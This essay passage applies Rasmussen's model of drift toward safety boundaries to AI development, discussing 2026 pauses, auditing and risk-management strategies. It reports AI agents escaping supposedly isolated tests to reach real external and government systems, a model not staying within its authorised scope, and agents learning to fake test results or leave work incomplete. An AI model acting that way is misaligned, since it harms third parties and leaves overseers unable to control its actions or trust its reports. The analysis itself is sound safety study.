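In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached another company's real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that summer and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

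These decisions are good evidence that drift is not inevitable, even under strong competition. The shelved release is the most persuasive because OpenAI's own tests led it to give up a product launch, whereas the summer pauses came only after an incident had shown that a safeguard didn't work.

Rasmussen's model allows for such decisions, but a pause is temporary, and he thought permanent pressure toward safety was necessary. At the drift of 0.1 units a week in the earlier example, a pause that restored 2 units of margin would delay the average crossing by 20 weeks, but the pressure causing the drift would remain.

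Outside auditors could provide a more lasting counter-pressure, because they would keep working between accidents. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded auditors meaningful internal access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed slowing development at capability checkpoints, which would not require an accident first.

The changes of 2026 may not last. If AI companies follow the pattern that Cook and Rasmussen described in hospitals, a long period without incidents will weaken the new safeguards even if the models have not become safer.

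### Three ways to control a hazard

Rasmussen distinguished three strategies for managing risk by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. He thought mature societies accept large accidents only if they are correspondingly rare, so an accident that does ten times as much damage has to happen about a tenth as often.

Managers can count frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work, and remove the most common causes. This approach suits an AI system's everyday mistakes, such as wrong answers or faulty code, if somebody records them. It works badly for rare failures, especially if developers replace a model every few months, because each model's record is short and less relevant to its successor. Four months without an accident, for example, are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate of up to nine accidents a year.

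Designers investigate each of the less frequent, medium-sized accidents, such as hotel fires and plane crashes, and improve the defences against them. Waymo's response after its car drove into a flooded road fits this strategy, as does any lasting improvement that OpenAI makes after the July incident. But the strategy requires that people can recover from the accident and understand it. Barkett and colleagues warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from.

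To prevent accidents that society cannot accept even once, such as a nuclear meltdown, engineers have to predict how they could happen and build several independent defences. They estimate a very low chance that all the defences will fail together, then check each one separately while the plant runs. Staff have to maintain the conditions that the prediction assumes. AI tests also rely on such an assumption, that the test is isolated, and in 2026 it did not hold. A developer can check isolation before every test without predicting what the model will do.

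Prediction is the natural strategy for the worst harms AI might cause, but AI systems do not yet meet its requirements. Rasmussen thought prediction suited well-defined hazards in equipment whose structure limits how an accident can develop. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor produces, but they have no comparable method for listing everything a general-purpose model might do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes risk methods from nuclear power, including numerical risk limits set by regulators, and concludes that applying such methods to general-purpose AI needs further work.

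In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues modelled an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by AGI, then examined what could happen if parts of the system or the links between them failed. The risks they found included poor performance, goals that conflict with people's, and enfeeblement. Such a list might be a first step, since it can suggest where defences are needed, but engineers would also need failure rates to show that those defences are good enough.

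An AI developer probably needs to combine all of Rasmussen's strategies. It can count everyday errors, investigate serious incidents and use predictive analysis for parts it understands well, such as access controls and shutdown systems. None of this yet gives a reliable estimate of the risk from the model itself.

### A boundary that moves by itself

With AI, the boundary in Rasmussen's diagram can itself move closer, in addition to the work drifting towards it. Checking one change in five may be enough when a model only suggests single lines of code, but too little when it runs experiments for hours without supervision. In the numerical illustration, a team whose safety habits had no drift would still reach the boundary after an average of 100 weeks if the boundary moved 0.1 units closer each week. More reliable models or better safeguards could also move the boundary outwards, so a more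 capable model does not always leave a smaller margin.

Developers rely largely on evaluations to find out where the boundary is. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the researchers who run these evaluations are struggling with fast development and high computing costs while the models become harder to measure. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". For AI developers, evaluations are that channel, and they are under the same time and cost pressures as the work they are supposed to measure.

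AI agents may add a source of drift that Rasmussen did not include. Training that rewards results can teach an agent to take shortcuts, such as leaving work incomplete or faking test results. Bodkin and colleagues list these among the faults that careful reviewers need to catch. If reviewers are also taking shortcuts, they will catch fewer of these faults.

Barkett and colleagues raise two further difficulties with comparing AI companies to older industries. Engineers could inspect a shuttle's seals and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation. AI developers are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, and some publish extensively about them. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but accept that this is hard to verify. They conclude that the evidence is consistent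 with normalisation but does not prove it.

Rasmussen insisted that researchers study each type of hazardous system separately instead of applying general conclusions across industries. Embedded auditors could do this for AI by recording, for each new model, how much code people reviewed, how long evaluators had to test it and whether anyone checked that the tests were isolated. If Rasmussen was right about drift, these defences should weaken together, and faster at companies under the most competitive pressure.
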